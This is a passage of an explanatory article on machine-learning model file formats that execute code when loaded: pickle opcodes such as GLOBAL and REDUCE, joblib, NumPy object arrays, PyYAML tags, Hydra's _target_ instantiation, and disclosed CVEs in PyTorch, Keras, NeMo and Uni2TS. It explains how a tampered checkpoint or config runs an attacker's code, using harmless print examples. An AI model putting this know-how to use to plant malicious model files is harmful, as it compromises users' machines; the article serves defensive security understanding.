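# Model checkpoint and configuration formats that execute code when loaded

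## What is in a saved model, and what happens when a program loads it?

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers. To share a model or resume training it later, people save those numbers to disk with whatever else a program needs to rebuild the model. Some file formats hold only values, while others hold instructions that the loading program carries out as it reads, so the author of the file decides part of what the reader's computer does. Pickle, Python's built-in storage format, works this way, and for years it was the usual format for models made with PyTorch, the leading library for building neural networks. The same problem occurs with some ways of reading YAML (a text format for settings), configuration files that name a Python function to call, and model repositories that include their own Python files.

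PyTorch's security policy classes models as programs and treats running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. People can easily overlook this and handle a downloaded model like a photograph or a spreadsheet, as something to open and look at.

### The files

A model's weights are its learned numbers, stored in arrays called tensors. The PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) lists the tensors in a small image classifier. Each of its five layers has one tensor of weights in the narrower sense and one of biases, which are constants the layer adds to its result. The first layer's weights form a 6 × 3 × 5 × 5 array, and the whole model has 62,006 numbers. PyTorch keeps the tensors in a `state_dict`, a dictionary that maps names such as `conv1.weight` to tensors. A large language model has the same arrangement, but with billions of numbers.

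A checkpoint is one or more files that hold a model's weights and often the state of its training run. Most of that extra state belongs to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Many optimizers keep running figures for every weight, such as an average of its recent adjustments, and without them a run can't resume from the same state. A full checkpoint may also record the number of passes through the training data and the latest error. Inkawhich estimates that such a checkpoint is two to three times the size of the model alone.

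Some training programs also save the state of their random-number generator, which sounds like the dullest file imaginable. It needed a security fix all the same. The change transformers' *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* closed a hole through which a malicious copy of that file could run code on machines with PyTorch versions older than 2.6. (Transformers is a widely used library for loading and training models. The company Hugging Face maintains it, and also runs the Hub, a public site with over two million models.)

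A program can't use a model's weights without other files. In a typical repository on the Hub, according to Hugging Face, the configuration file `config.json` gives settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into units and gives each unit a number. `tokenizer.json` holds the learned vocabulary, and `tokenizer_config.json` lists special markers and the longest input the model accepts. If the weights are too big for one file, the repository stores them in several, called shards, with an index that maps each tensor's name to its shard.

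### One ordinary load

With the transformers library, loading takes a single line of Python, a call to a function named `from_pretrained`. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains what goes on behind it:

1. The library downloads the repository's files, or finds them in a local folder.
2. It reads `config.json` and picks the Python class for that architecture. The architecture is the model's skeleton: which layers there are, and what arithmetic each one does.
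3. It builds a model of that class with the given settings. At this point the weights are random and the model's output is meaningless.
4. It opens the weight files and rebuilds the tensors in memory.
5. It puts each tensor into the slot in the model that has the same name.

The result is a model object in memory that takes an input and returns an output. The tokenizer loads separately in much the same way. People who use PyTorch directly write the steps themselves. They create the model from a class in their own code, call `torch.load` on the checkpoint, pass the result to `load_state_dict`, and call `eval()` to switch the model from training mode to evaluation mode.

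In this plain version, whoever wrote the files has little opportunity to do harm. The class in step 2 comes from the library, the settings are numbers and short strings, and in step 4 the library prefers safetensors, a format that holds tensors and a short header, with no instructions to run. Small changes to these steps give the files' author more control over what runs. If the weights are in a pickle, an unrestricted loader follows the pickle's instructions in step 4. If the configuration names a Python function and the library calls it, that function runs earlier, while the library is still building the model. If the library lacks the architecture, the repository may supply its own Python for step 2, which the library imports when the user sets `trust_remote_code`.

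### Descriptions and instructions

Serialization turns objects in memory into bytes, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. There are two quite different ways to do it. Suppose a program wants to save a tensor that holds the numbers 1.0 and 2.0. It can write a description:

```
type: float32    shape: 2    values: 1.0, 2.0
```

Or it can write instructions for making the tensor again:

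```
find the function that builds tensors
call it with 1.0, 2.0
```

The program that reads the instructions is far more flexible than the one that reads the description, because it only has to find functions and call them, whereas the other needs built-in support for tensors. The notation doesn't limit the instructions to functions that build tensors. If those two lines contained `print` and "hello" instead, the program would print "hello" when the user thought it was only opening a file.

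In Python, functions and classes are both callables. A pickle refers to callables by name and does not contain their code, according to the documentation of Python's *pickle*. This provides limited protection, because every Python installation already includes callables that run whatever text they receive.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, call the two families data-based and code-based formats. Real files mix the two. A PyTorch checkpoint with the ending `.pt` or `.pth` is normally a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the archive stores the numbers as raw bytes in separate entries, and an entry named `data.pkl` holds the pickle that puts them together. Nearly all of a large checkpoint is therefore inert data, and the pickle, which is the part that matters for security, can be tiny.

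The safety of a descriptive format depends on what the description can refer to and what the loader does with it. Digregorio and colleagues examined sharing mechanisms that restore complete models and are advertised as secure. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a file's author run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library that describes a model's structure in JSON, a text format for structured data.

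Researchers disagree on how to classify some formats. SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow library, stores a model as a graph of operations. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* rates SavedModel as inherently safer than pickle because it offers no direct way to run arbitrary Python, while Digregorio and colleagues list arbitrary code execution as possible by design. The graph contains no Python, but an attacker can abuse some TensorFlow operations to access files and the network, so the more cautious classification seems right for a file from a stranger.

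### Why researchers wanted instructions

Developers save models with pickle mostly because it is convenient. Saving an entire PyTorch model as a Python object takes one short line, which Inkawhich describes as the least code of any method. Pickle can also save almost any object in memory, whereas JSON by default handles only a few basic types and no programmer-defined classes. This suits users of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, who often want to save a fitted model as one complete object.

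A pickle of a whole model records where the model's class is defined but doesn't include the class itself, so the file can stop loading if someone reorganises the code. Inkawhich recommends saving only the `state_dict` for this reason, rather than for security.

New architectures are harder to describe in a configuration file. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, point out that early neural networks used standard layers, which a configuration file could describe in full. But if a researcher invents a new way to encode the position of words, existing configuration formats have no entry for it. Either the researcher has to publish the Python code with the weights, or every user has to rewrite it.

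Complicated settings create a similar but weaker need. Libraries with many interchangeable parts often use Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta, in which a settings file can name the class to build. In October 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on the Hub, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way.

Descriptive formats have gained ground since. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022, and GGUF, a format for running language models quickly, followed in August 2023. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) adopted safetensors as a project in April 2026. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, surveyed Hub repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickles in about 44.9% of them. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, looked only at popular repositories created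 between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickles in 9.3% of 10,023. The lower figure suggests that people who publish a new model now usually choose another format. It does not show that the old files have gone away, since Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of every age.

### Some security terms

*Arbitrary code execution* means whoever wrote a file can make the process that loads it run any instructions, with that process's permissions. If the process can read a password or delete a folder, so can the file's author.

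A program that uses an *allowlist* permits only what is on the list, while one that uses a *blocklist* permits everything except what is on the list. An allowlist therefore blocks harmless files that need something unusual, and a blocklist lets through any danger that its maintainers did not think of. The `weights_only` option of `torch.load` applies an allowlist to the callables in a checkpoint. Many scanners, which inspect a file before anyone loads it, rely on blocklists.

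A cryptographic *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file's bytes. Changing even one byte changes the hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Hugging Face suggests that users who load a model that comes with its own Python code specify the hash of an exact revision, so that later edits to the repository don't affect them. A hash identifies a file but does not show whether the file is safe.

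*Measurement* means recording a file's hash so that a verifier can later compare it with an expected value. An *integrity policy* is a set of rules an operating system follows to measure files, or refuse to run them, based on their hash, signature or origin. These rules mostly apply to programs, whereas a checkpoint usually arrives as a data file that an approved program, Python, opens.

### The formats compared

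| Format | What it is for | Can loading run code from the file? | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (`.pt`, `.pth`, `.bin`, `.ckpt`) | Saving almost any Python object; PyTorch weights and training state | Yes | `weights_only=True`, the default in PyTorch since version 2.6 |
| joblib (`.joblib`) | Saving scikit-learn models | Yes, because it uses pickle | Trusted sources only, or the skops format, which makes users approve unfamiliar types |
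| YAML | Settings that people can read and edit | Only if the loader builds arbitrary Python objects | A safe loader, such as `yaml.safe_load` |
| Hydra-style configuration | Settings plus the names of the classes to build | Yes, if the program calls whatever name it finds | An allowlist of permitted classes |
| Repository with its own Python | Architectures that the library lacks | Yes, once the user permits it | Leaving `trust_remote_code` off, or reviewing the code and fixing the revision |
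| safetensors | Weights and a short JSON header | No, though a program can misuse text from the header | The format itself, plus care with the files that come with it |
| GGUF (`.gguf`) | Weights and settings for running language models | No, barring a bug in the reading program | An up-to-date reading program |

A file's ending doesn't reliably show which row it belongs in. Of 10,125 files whose endings suggested pickle, Qin and colleagues found 580 that load without it. Other files can contain pickle even though their endings don't suggest it. For example, NVIDIA's `.nemo` files are archives that can have a `.pt` file inside.

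### Who might alter such a file

The most obvious attacker is a stranger on a public hub. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a popular model, adds harmful code and uploads the result as an improved version. Such an upload would hardly stand out, because Palo Alto Networks notes that people with no known affiliation constantly publish modified versions of well-known models. The attacker can also hijack a trusted publisher's account, along with its reputation and download count, or tamper with a mirror site between the publisher and the user.

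An insider needs none of this. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced that `torch.load` would become restrictive by default, illustrates the danger with an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who had attacked large computing clusters.

Anyone who can write to a cluster's shared storage, whether a colleague, a compromised account or another program, could also tamper with a checkpoint. Siddiq and colleagues describe a similar attack on a single machine, where an attacker replaces the stored copy of a model that the user downloaded earlier, and the next load runs the attacker's code without using the network. On a cluster, people have little reason to suspect checkpoints that their own training run produced and that may never have left the building. But a job that restarts after a crash often loads the newest checkpoint in its folder with nobody watching, and the job may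 have permissions that the person who altered the file lacks.

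## How does opening a pickle file run code?

A pickle file is a program, and opening it runs the program. Comments in Python's source code describe a small virtual computer, the pickle machine, which carries out a list of instructions called opcodes, each once and in order, until it reaches one named STOP. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 opcodes, most of which do simple things such as putting a number or a piece of text in memory. The machine has no loops, tests or arithmetic of its own, and is dangerous only because it can call Python functions, which have all three.

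### The stack, the memo and the opcodes that matter

The machine keeps its work in two places. The first is the *stack*, a pile of objects that opcodes add to or remove from at the top. To build the list [1, 2], a pickle puts an empty list on the stack, puts 1 on top of it, and uses the APPEND opcode to move the 1 into the list. Then it does the same with 2. When the machine reaches STOP, it returns the object on top of the stack to the program that opened the file.

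The *memo* is a set of numbered slots for objects that the machine will use again. If a model's settings refer to the same list in two places, the machine builds the list once and stores it in the memo. It fetches the stored list the second time, so the rebuilt settings share one list, as the originals did.

Numbers, text, lists and dictionaries all have opcodes of their own. A tensor doesn't, and neither does a class that some researcher wrote last week. Pickle handles such objects with general-purpose opcodes, chiefly these:

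- GLOBAL reads two names from the file: a module, which is a unit of Python code already installed on the machine, and something inside that module. It imports the module if necessary, looks up the second name and puts whatever it finds on the stack. Newer pickles use STACK_GLOBAL, which does the same but takes the two names from the stack.
- REDUCE takes a callable and a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) off the stack, calls the callable with those values as its arguments, and puts the result on the stack.

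By default, GLOBAL accepts any name, including those of standard Python functions that delete files, open network connections and run operating-system commands.

GLOBAL can run code even without REDUCE. Ohayon and colleagues point out that Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports the module. A pickle that only names something in an installed module may therefore run that code.

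Researchers differ on which opcodes they count as dangerous. Ohayon and colleagues name six that allow code execution: GLOBAL, REDUCE, and four that create objects from classes. Qin and colleagues have a longer list, in three groups: opcodes that import something, opcodes that invoke it, and opcodes that alter an existing object. They count BUILD among those that invoke, because it restores an object's saved state and, if the class has a method named `__setstate__`, calls that method. Their third group includes common opcodes such as APPEND and SETITEM, which adds an entry to a dictionary. The longer list seems right, because a pickle can import and change an object that the running program already uses, such as a table of settings, and the program will later act on the changed version.

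### One pickle, opcode by opcode

Pickle has six versions, called protocols, numbered 0 to 5. Protocol 0 is the original and consists of printable text, so people can read it with some patience. This is a complete pickle file of 29 bytes:

```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

The characters `c`, `(`, `S`, `t`, `R` and `.` are opcodes, and the rest is text they operate on. The table shows the stack after each step, with its bottom on the left.

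| In the file | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `builtins` and `print` | GLOBAL | Finds `print` in the module `builtins` | `print` |
| `(` | MARK | Puts down a marker | `print`, marker |
| `S'hello'` | STRING | Adds a piece of text | `print`, marker, `'hello'` |
| `t` | TUPLE | Packs everything above the marker into a tuple and removes the marker | `print`, `('hello',)` |
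| `R` | REDUCE | Calls `print('hello')` and keeps what it returns | `None` |
| `.` | STOP | Returns the top object to the program | empty |

`None` is Python's value for "nothing", which is what `print` returns. The word "hello" appears on the screen at the REDUCE step, while the function that opens the file is still running. A careful programmer might add a check afterwards:

```python
model = pickle.load(file)
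if not isinstance(model, dict):
    raise TypeError("this is not a checkpoint")
```

With the file above, the check correctly finds `None` instead of a dictionary and stops with an error, but only after the pickle has printed "hello". No check on the result can stop the code in the file, because there is no result until the pickle has finished running.

Checking the loaded object may not reveal that a pickle ran code. After calling `print`, a pickle can discard the returned `None` with the `POP` opcode and then build an ordinary dictionary of tensors. The model then loads without errors and gives good answers.

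### How an object's author chooses the call

People rarely write opcodes by hand; `pickle.dump` writes them. If it has no opcode for an object's type, it calls a method of that object, normally `__reduce__`, that returns instructions for rebuilding it. According to Python's documentation, the method usually returns a tuple of two to six items. The first is a callable and the second is a tuple of arguments for it. The others are optional and cover the object's saved state and any contents to add once the object exists.

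Whoever writes the class writes this method, and can return any callable with any arguments:

```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))
```

Saving a `Greeting` with protocol 0 gives the same file as in the table, except for a different opcode for the text and some memo entries. Python runs `__reduce__` when it saves the object, on the author's computer. The file contains the name `print` and the text "hello" but nothing about the class `Greeting`, so the person who loads it doesn't need that class and never sees it.

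Most uses of this feature are legitimate, and some are hard to replace. Python's documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. An open file can't usefully be saved as a value, so the class saves the file's name and the current line number. On loading, its `__setstate__` method reopens the file and reads forward to that line. Kellas and colleagues sketch a similar example for machine learning, in which a tensor's `__reduce__` specifies a function that reads the weights from a separate file.

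Ordinary pickles can contain calls too. One test case in Python's source code saves a short list containing numbers, text and a sequence of three raw bytes. Protocol 0 has no opcode for raw bytes, so the pickle uses GLOBAL to find a text-encoding function and REDUCE to call it. A loader therefore can't refuse every REDUCE without rejecting ordinary pickles like this one. Instead, programmers can choose which callables the loader accepts by overriding `find_class`, the method that looks up names for GLOBAL. A loader restricted in this way is called a restricted unpickler.

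### Where the pickle sits in a PyTorch file

Since version 1.6, PyTorch has written checkpoints as uncompressed ZIP archives with this layout:

```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl       the pickle
├── byteorder      the order of bytes within each number
├── data/
│   ├── 0          raw numbers
│   ├── 1          raw numbers
│   └── ...
└── version
```

Each entry under `data/` is a *storage*, a flat sequence of numbers. Several tensors can share a storage, and PyTorch saves each storage whole. In an example from its documentation, saving a five-number slice of a 999-number tensor writes all 999 numbers to the file.

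A storage doesn't record which tensor it belongs to or what shape that tensor has. The pickle does. For a tensor that holds 1.0 and 2.0, the relevant part of `data.pkl` looks like this, somewhat simplified:

```
GLOBAL      torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2
BINPERSID   storage "0", two 32-bit numbers
            start at 0, shape (2), step (1)
REDUCE
```

The BINPERSID opcode refers to an object stored outside the pickle. The loading program has to find that object, and PyTorch looks for it under `data/`. The REDUCE opcode then calls a PyTorch function that combines the stored numbers with their shape.

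`torch.load` opens the archive, runs `data.pkl`, and fetches each storage when the pickle refers to it. A harmless checkpoint calls the rebuilding function once for every tensor. The small image classifier with 62,006 numbers has ten tensors, so loading it takes ten calls, each using GLOBAL and REDUCE as in the "hello" example. Someone could make the checkpoint also print "hello" by adding a few bytes to `data.pkl`, without changing any weights. The model's accuracy would stay the same, so an accuracy test would not reveal the added code.

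For years, `torch.load` ran `data.pkl` with Python's ordinary unpickler by default. It now defaults to a restricted unpickler, and setting `weights_only=False` restores the ordinary one.

PyTorch departs from this layout for tensors from some devices, such as those it reaches through the XLA compiler. It stores the numbers in these tensors inside the pickle as NumPy arrays, so the `data/` folder may be missing.

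### joblib and scikit-learn

Users of scikit-learn usually save their models with pickle or joblib. According to joblib's *Serialization and memory-mapped loading*, joblib handles large arrays better than pickle does. It writes them as raw bytes, which several processes can then read from a single copy in memory. The rest of the file is pickle and runs in the same way when loaded.

joblib's maintainers are unusually blunt about trust. They designed `joblib.load` for files that the user's own code or close collaborators wrote, and they equate loading anyone else's file with running untrusted code. They won't try to restrict what a file can do, because they consider such restrictions "fragile by design". If a security report begins with a malicious joblib file, they treat it as out of scope, since the user shouldn't have opened the file. This may sound like a shrug, but at least it leaves no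 doubt about who is responsible. PyTorch's developers chose to build a restricted loader, though they had an easier job: a dictionary of tensors needs only a handful of callables, whereas a scikit-learn model may combine objects from many classes and several libraries.

scikit-learn's *Model persistence* gives the same warning for pickle, joblib and a third tool, cloudpickle. Where ordinary pickle stores only a function's name, cloudpickle can put the code itself in the file, including functions that a user typed into a notebook and never saved anywhere else. This is handy for a model with a home-made preprocessing step. It also means that the author of a file doesn't depend on what the reader happens to have installed.

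Scikit-learn's maintainers consider ONNX the most secure format for people who only need predictions. ONNX describes a model as a graph of operations. The maintainers still advise running ONNX models in a sandbox, with limited access to the rest of the computer, because a graph can describe arbitrary computations and might use up the machine's processing time or memory. ONNX doesn't support every scikit-learn model, and it doesn't preserve the original Python object.

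People who need the Python object back can use skops, a format made for scikit-learn models. Like a pickle file, a skops file contains the names of types and functions, but the loader checks those names before building anything and builds only what is trusted by default or approved by the user. The user calls `get_untrusted_types` to list the names that aren't trusted by default. In the documentation's example, the list for an XGBoost classifier has three names, two of them from XGBoost. The user reviews the list and passes the acceptable names to `load`.

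The safety of loading a skops file depends heavily on the user reviewing the list of types. Earlier versions accepted `trusted=True`, which skipped the review, and the developers removed the option in version 0.10 to encourage users to check the list. A hurried user can still pass the whole list back to `load`, as the documentation's example does right after printing it. Someone who doesn't know XGBoost has little basis for judging whether `xgboost.core.Booster` is safe. skops's developers don't audit the outside libraries they support, and they recommend loading skops files only from trusted sources, as with any other format.

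skops can't store a user's own functions, and it is slower than pickle. It also comes with a command that converts old pickles, which seems like the obvious thing to do with a suspicious file. It isn't, because the command loads the pickle in order to convert it, and any code in the file runs at that point.

### NumPy object arrays

NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers, has its own file format, `.npy`. An ordinary `.npy` file describes an array. A short header gives the array's type and shape, and the numbers follow as raw bytes. But a NumPy array can also hold arbitrary Python objects, such as lists of different lengths. Raw bytes can't represent those, so NumPy stores the contents of such an *object array* as a pickle.

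For a long time, `numpy.load` opened both plain arrays and object arrays, which are stored as pickles, by default. A file that looked like a table of numbers could therefore run code when the user had no reason to expect it. Someone reported this to CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. On NumPy's issue tracker, one contributor called the entry "largely bogus" but agreed that it would have been better to load object arrays only on request. The default had remained for historical reasons, and the contributors worried about breaking programs that relied on it. Since version 1.16.3, released in April 2019, `numpy.load` has loaded object arrays only if the user sets `allow_pickle=True`.

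The refusal also shows whether a file needs pickle. Qin and colleagues used it to sort the NumPy files in their survey.

### A warning and its history

Pickle once had something close to an allowlist. Up to Python 2.2, REDUCE refused to call a function unless someone had registered it as a safe constructor or marked it with an attribute named `__safe_for_unpickling__`. But according to comments in Python's source code, an older opcode for creating objects checked only that the attribute existed, so it accepted even classes explicitly marked as unsafe. Another opcode with nearly the same job didn't check at all. Python 2.3, released in 2003, removed the checks and "any pretense" that loading an untrusted pickle might be safe. Nobody had done a proper security analysis, and the developers saw no use of pickle that justified doing one.

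Only a warning in the documentation remained. The older wording, in Python's archived pages, is rather mild: pickle "is not intended to be secure" against faulty or malicious data. The current version states in bold that the module is not secure and that a pickle can execute arbitrary code.

Many programmers read the warning without realizing how easy an attack is. *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (2011), a March post on the programming blog Made of Bugs, describes a project that accepted pickles from anyone on the network. Its author polled friends and found that few of them knew how easily someone could exploit such a service. *Sour Pickles* (2011), a talk at the Black Hat security conference that August, took it as known that pickle could run functions and focused on the practical details, because the published exploits were only toy examples.

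Both were about programs that exchanged pickles over a network. Ten years later, *Never a dill moment* (2021), by the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that many machine-learning models are pickle files. Researchers had been exchanging models in this form for years by then. The company also released fickling, a tool that takes a pickle apart without running it. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) credits the makers of fickling as the first to observe what pickle's popularity meant for the security of machine learning.

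Pickle has survived partly because it is convenient. As Trail of Bits notes, it comes with Python and needs no extra packages. Python's developers have also promised to keep old pickles readable, which they do by never changing what an opcode means. This helps users, but it also means they have never had to convert their files for a new version of Python.

Ohayon and colleagues add that safetensors holds only the weights, so people must share the architecture separately, while a pickle keeps everything together. But an ordinary pickle doesn't include the code of the model's class either, which limits this advantage.

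Conversion also has problems. Kellas and colleagues mention incompatibilities between formats and observe that people who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle file alongside the new one for older programs.

### How common pickle files still are

In the latest measurement, from October 2026, Qin and colleagues reported that 9.3% of popular new Hub repositories contained pickle files. Those 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle files, about ten each. The repositories' publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

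The earlier count by Kellas and colleagues covered repositories of all ages and put the share at about 44.9%. It found that roughly 21% of the repositories had their models in no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate of 80% for 2023, from a study of open models in general. The figures aren't directly comparable because each study counted something different, but they do suggest a decline.

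Monthly downloads from repositories with pickles rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, but many of those downloads probably didn't involve opening a pickle. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion were from repositories that also had a safetensors copy, which the transformers library loads by default when both are available. Repositories with only pickles still had just over 400 million downloads a month.

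The number of uploads is harder to reconcile with a decline. Ohayon and colleagues report that over two recent quarters, people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to the Hub, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. They counted uploads to all repositories, including rarely visited ones, while Qin and colleagues looked only at popular repositories. Some pickle files are also uploaded by accident. The transformers library automatically saves a training run's settings in a pickle file named `training_args.bin`, so a researcher who publishes the weights as safetensors may upload a pickle without meaning to.

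## How can a YAML or JSON configuration file run code?

Some programs run code because of what a configuration file contains, even though the file is ordinary readable text and looks much safer than a pickle. Sometimes the parser, which turns the text into Python values, calls a function that the file names. In other cases the parser returns only plain values such as numbers and text, and the program then uses some of that text as the name of a function to call. A safer parser doesn't prevent this second kind of call, because it happens after parsing.

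Python's built-in JSON parser builds only basic values, so a JSON file can do harm only through the program that uses them. Some YAML parsers can do much more than build basic values.

### Python tags in YAML

A YAML file usually holds names and values:

```yaml
layers: 5
activation: relu
```

A parser turns this into a dictionary with the number 5 and the text "relu". YAML also has *tags*, labels beginning with an exclamation mark that give the type of a value. For example, `!!str 5` means the text "5" instead of the number. PyYAML, the usual YAML library for Python, adds tags for Python's own objects. `!!python/name:` looks something up in a Python module, and `!!python/object/apply:` calls a callable with arguments from the file:

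```yaml
layers: 5
greeting: !!python/object/apply:builtins.print ["hello"]
```

PyYAML's unrestricted loader prints "hello" while reading this file, then returns a dictionary in which `greeting` is `None`. The tags do much the same thing as pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes because both are based on pickle's protocol for saving objects. When PyYAML saves an object of a type it has no specific handler for, it uses the object's pickle methods to get a callable and its arguments, then writes them out as text.

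Programmers can choose between several loaders, of which three matter here:

| Loader | What it builds today | Can the file make it call a function? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (`UnsafeLoader`, or the older name `Loader`) | Any Python object, importing modules if necessary | Yes |
| Full (`FullLoader`) | Basic values, some Python types such as tuples, and references to things in modules that the program has already imported | Not by design, though versions before 5.4 had flaws that allowed it |
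| Safe (`SafeLoader`, or the function `yaml.safe_load`) | Text, numbers, dates, lists, dictionaries and a few other standard types | No |

A YAML file that contains only plain values can still let an attacker use up memory, although it doesn't run the attacker's code. YAML lets a file define a value once and refer to it many times, so a short file can expand into an enormous structure. OmegaConf, the library Hydra uses to handle its settings, limits this expansion by default in version 2.4, according to Hydra's *Current breaking changes*.

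### How PyYAML changed its default

From PyYAML's first release in 2006, plain `yaml.load` used the unsafe loader, and the safe version was a separate function, `yaml.safe_load`. The maintainers tried to reverse this in version 4.1, in June 2018, but soon withdrew the release. As a compromise, version 5.1, in March 2019, made `yaml.load` print a warning and use a new full loader if the programmer didn't choose a loader. The full loader was supposed to support most of Python's types without allowing arbitrary code execution.

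The full loader in 5.1 had two main restrictions. It looked up names only in modules that the program had already imported, and it called only classes, so it would have refused to call `print`, which is a function. But creating an object from a class can also run code. Creating an object from Python's `Popen` class, for instance, starts another program. This flaw received the identifier CVE-2019-20477, and version 5.2 removed the `apply` tag from the full loader.

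A related tag, `!!python/object/new:`, remained. A file could use it to create a class with an ordinary method replaced by a function of the attacker's choice, which PyYAML would call while filling the new object with data (CVE-2020-1747). Version 5.3.1 blocked the method names that the attack relied on. Researchers then found an attack that avoided those names by using built-in classes that call any function passed to them (CVE-2020-14343). In version 5.4, released in January 2021, the maintainers moved the tags that build arbitrary objects to the unsafe loader.

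Since PyYAML 6.0, released in October 2021, `yaml.load` has had no default loader, and calling it without naming one raises an error. This makes the choice visible in the code, but a programmer who wants an old script to work again can write `Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader`.

TensorFlow's version of Keras could save a model's structure as YAML, and the function that rebuilt the model from that file called `yaml.unsafe_load`. Anyone who could supply the file could therefore run code on the machine that loaded it. The developers disclosed the flaw in 2021 as CVE-2021-37678, removed YAML support instead of repairing it, and directed users to JSON. Switching to JSON got rid of the YAML tags, but it didn't prevent the Keras flaws that Digregorio and colleagues later found, because the library still had to turn names in the JSON into Python objects.

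### A setting that names a callable

Hydra deliberately turns names in a configuration file into objects, so that researchers can compare several optimizers or model designs without editing their program each time. Omry Yadan started the project at Facebook in 2019. Meta no longer maintains it. In *Hydra's next chapter*, Yadan announced its move to an independent organisation.

A normal entry for a model might look like this:

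```yaml
model:
  _target_: my_app.Classifier
  layers: 5
```

The program passes this entry to a function named `hydra.utils.instantiate()`, which does the following:

1. It reads the value of `_target_` and splits the name into a module and something inside that module. Here the module is `my_app`.
2. It imports the module and finds `Classifier` in it.
3. It calls `Classifier` with the remaining keys as named arguments, which amounts to `Classifier(layers=5)`.
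4. It returns the result, a model with five layers.

The function also accepts callables that have nothing to do with models:

```yaml
model:
  _target_: builtins.print
  _args_: ["hello"]
```

`print` has no setting called `layers`, so this entry replaces that line with `_args_`, Hydra's key for arguments without names. Hydra finds `print` in Python's `builtins` module and calls `print("hello")`. The message appears on the screen, and the program receives `None` in place of a model. The `builtins.` prefix is necessary because a bare built-in name such as `len` produces an error, according to Hydra's documentation.

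By default, Hydra also processes entries nested inside other entries. If a trainer's settings contain an optimizer and a dataset, each with its own `_target_`, one call builds all of them. This is convenient for large experiments, but it means a harmful entry can sit many levels down in a configuration that otherwise looks normal.

Neither example contains a Python tag, so the safe YAML loader accepts both, and the same settings would work in JSON. Hydra Slayer is a smaller library that imitates this part of Hydra. In the example on the PyPI page *Hydra Slayer*, a program reads a file with `yaml.safe_load` and then passes the result to a function that builds the object named under `_target_`. A reviewer who searched this program for unsafe YAML loaders would find none.

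### Three libraries that trusted the model's settings

In January 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published a study of three libraries that passed settings from downloaded models to `instantiate()`. The libraries came from NVIDIA, Salesforce, and a partnership between Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). Popular models that use these libraries had tens of millions of downloads in total.

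All three libraries used `instantiate()` only to build their own classes with simple arguments. Their developers seem to have overlooked that it would also call any other class or function. The researchers tested each flaw by naming Python's built-in `exec` function and giving it a string of code to run. Because `exec` runs any Python code, an attacker didn't need to find a suitable function for each task.

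#### NeMo

NeMo is NVIDIA's framework for building AI models, including speech models. A `.nemo` archive contains PyTorch weights and a configuration file named `model_config.yaml`. The related `.qnemo` format has safetensors weights instead of PyTorch weights.

A user loads a `.nemo` file with `restore_from()`, or with `from_pretrained()`, which takes a model's name and first downloads its file from the Hub. NeMo then reads `model_config.yaml` and eventually passes the settings to `instantiate()`. The vulnerable versions never checked the settings. They also called `instantiate()` before the model's class began to initialise, so an attacker didn't have to make the harmful entry fit into a working model.

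The weights in a `.nemo` file could also contain a pickle, but Palo Alto Networks expected PyTorch's restricted loader to stop it from running arbitrary code. The text configuration file in the same archive had no such protection, so it was easier for an attacker to exploit.

The flaw had apparently existed since at least 2020. By January 2026, the Hub had more than 700 models in NeMo's format from various developers, including NVIDIA's popular Parakeet models. NVIDIA recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-23304, rated it high severity and fixed it in NeMo 2.3.2.

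#### Uni2TS

Uni2TS is a Salesforce library for forecasting time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a shop's daily sales. Salesforce published it in 2024 with a family of models called Moirai. The library stores a model's weights only in safetensors format and its settings in a separate `config.json`.

This arrangement is safe for models in Hugging Face's main libraries because the libraries pass basic JSON values to classes fixed in their code. The file can set the number of layers, for example, but not which function to call. Developers of other models can use `PyTorchModelHubMixin`, which reads `config.json` and passes the values to their own class. A little-used feature lets them register a function that converts a particular setting before it is passed on.

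Uni2TS registered such a function for one of its settings, and that function called `instantiate()`. When a user ran `from_pretrained()` on a Moirai model, Hugging Face's component read the file and passed the setting to the Uni2TS function. Hydra then called whatever the setting named, before the model class received the value.

Salesforce's Moirai models had hundreds of thousands of downloads, and others had published adaptations. The company fixed the library on 31 July 2025 and recorded the flaw as CVE-2026-22584, also rated high severity.

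#### FlexTok

FlexTok, from Apple and EPFL, converts images into a form that a model can process, and back again. It too uses only safetensors. When it loads a model from the Hub, it reads the settings from `config.json` and passes parts of them to `instantiate()`. When it loads a safetensors file directly, it takes the settings from the file's header.

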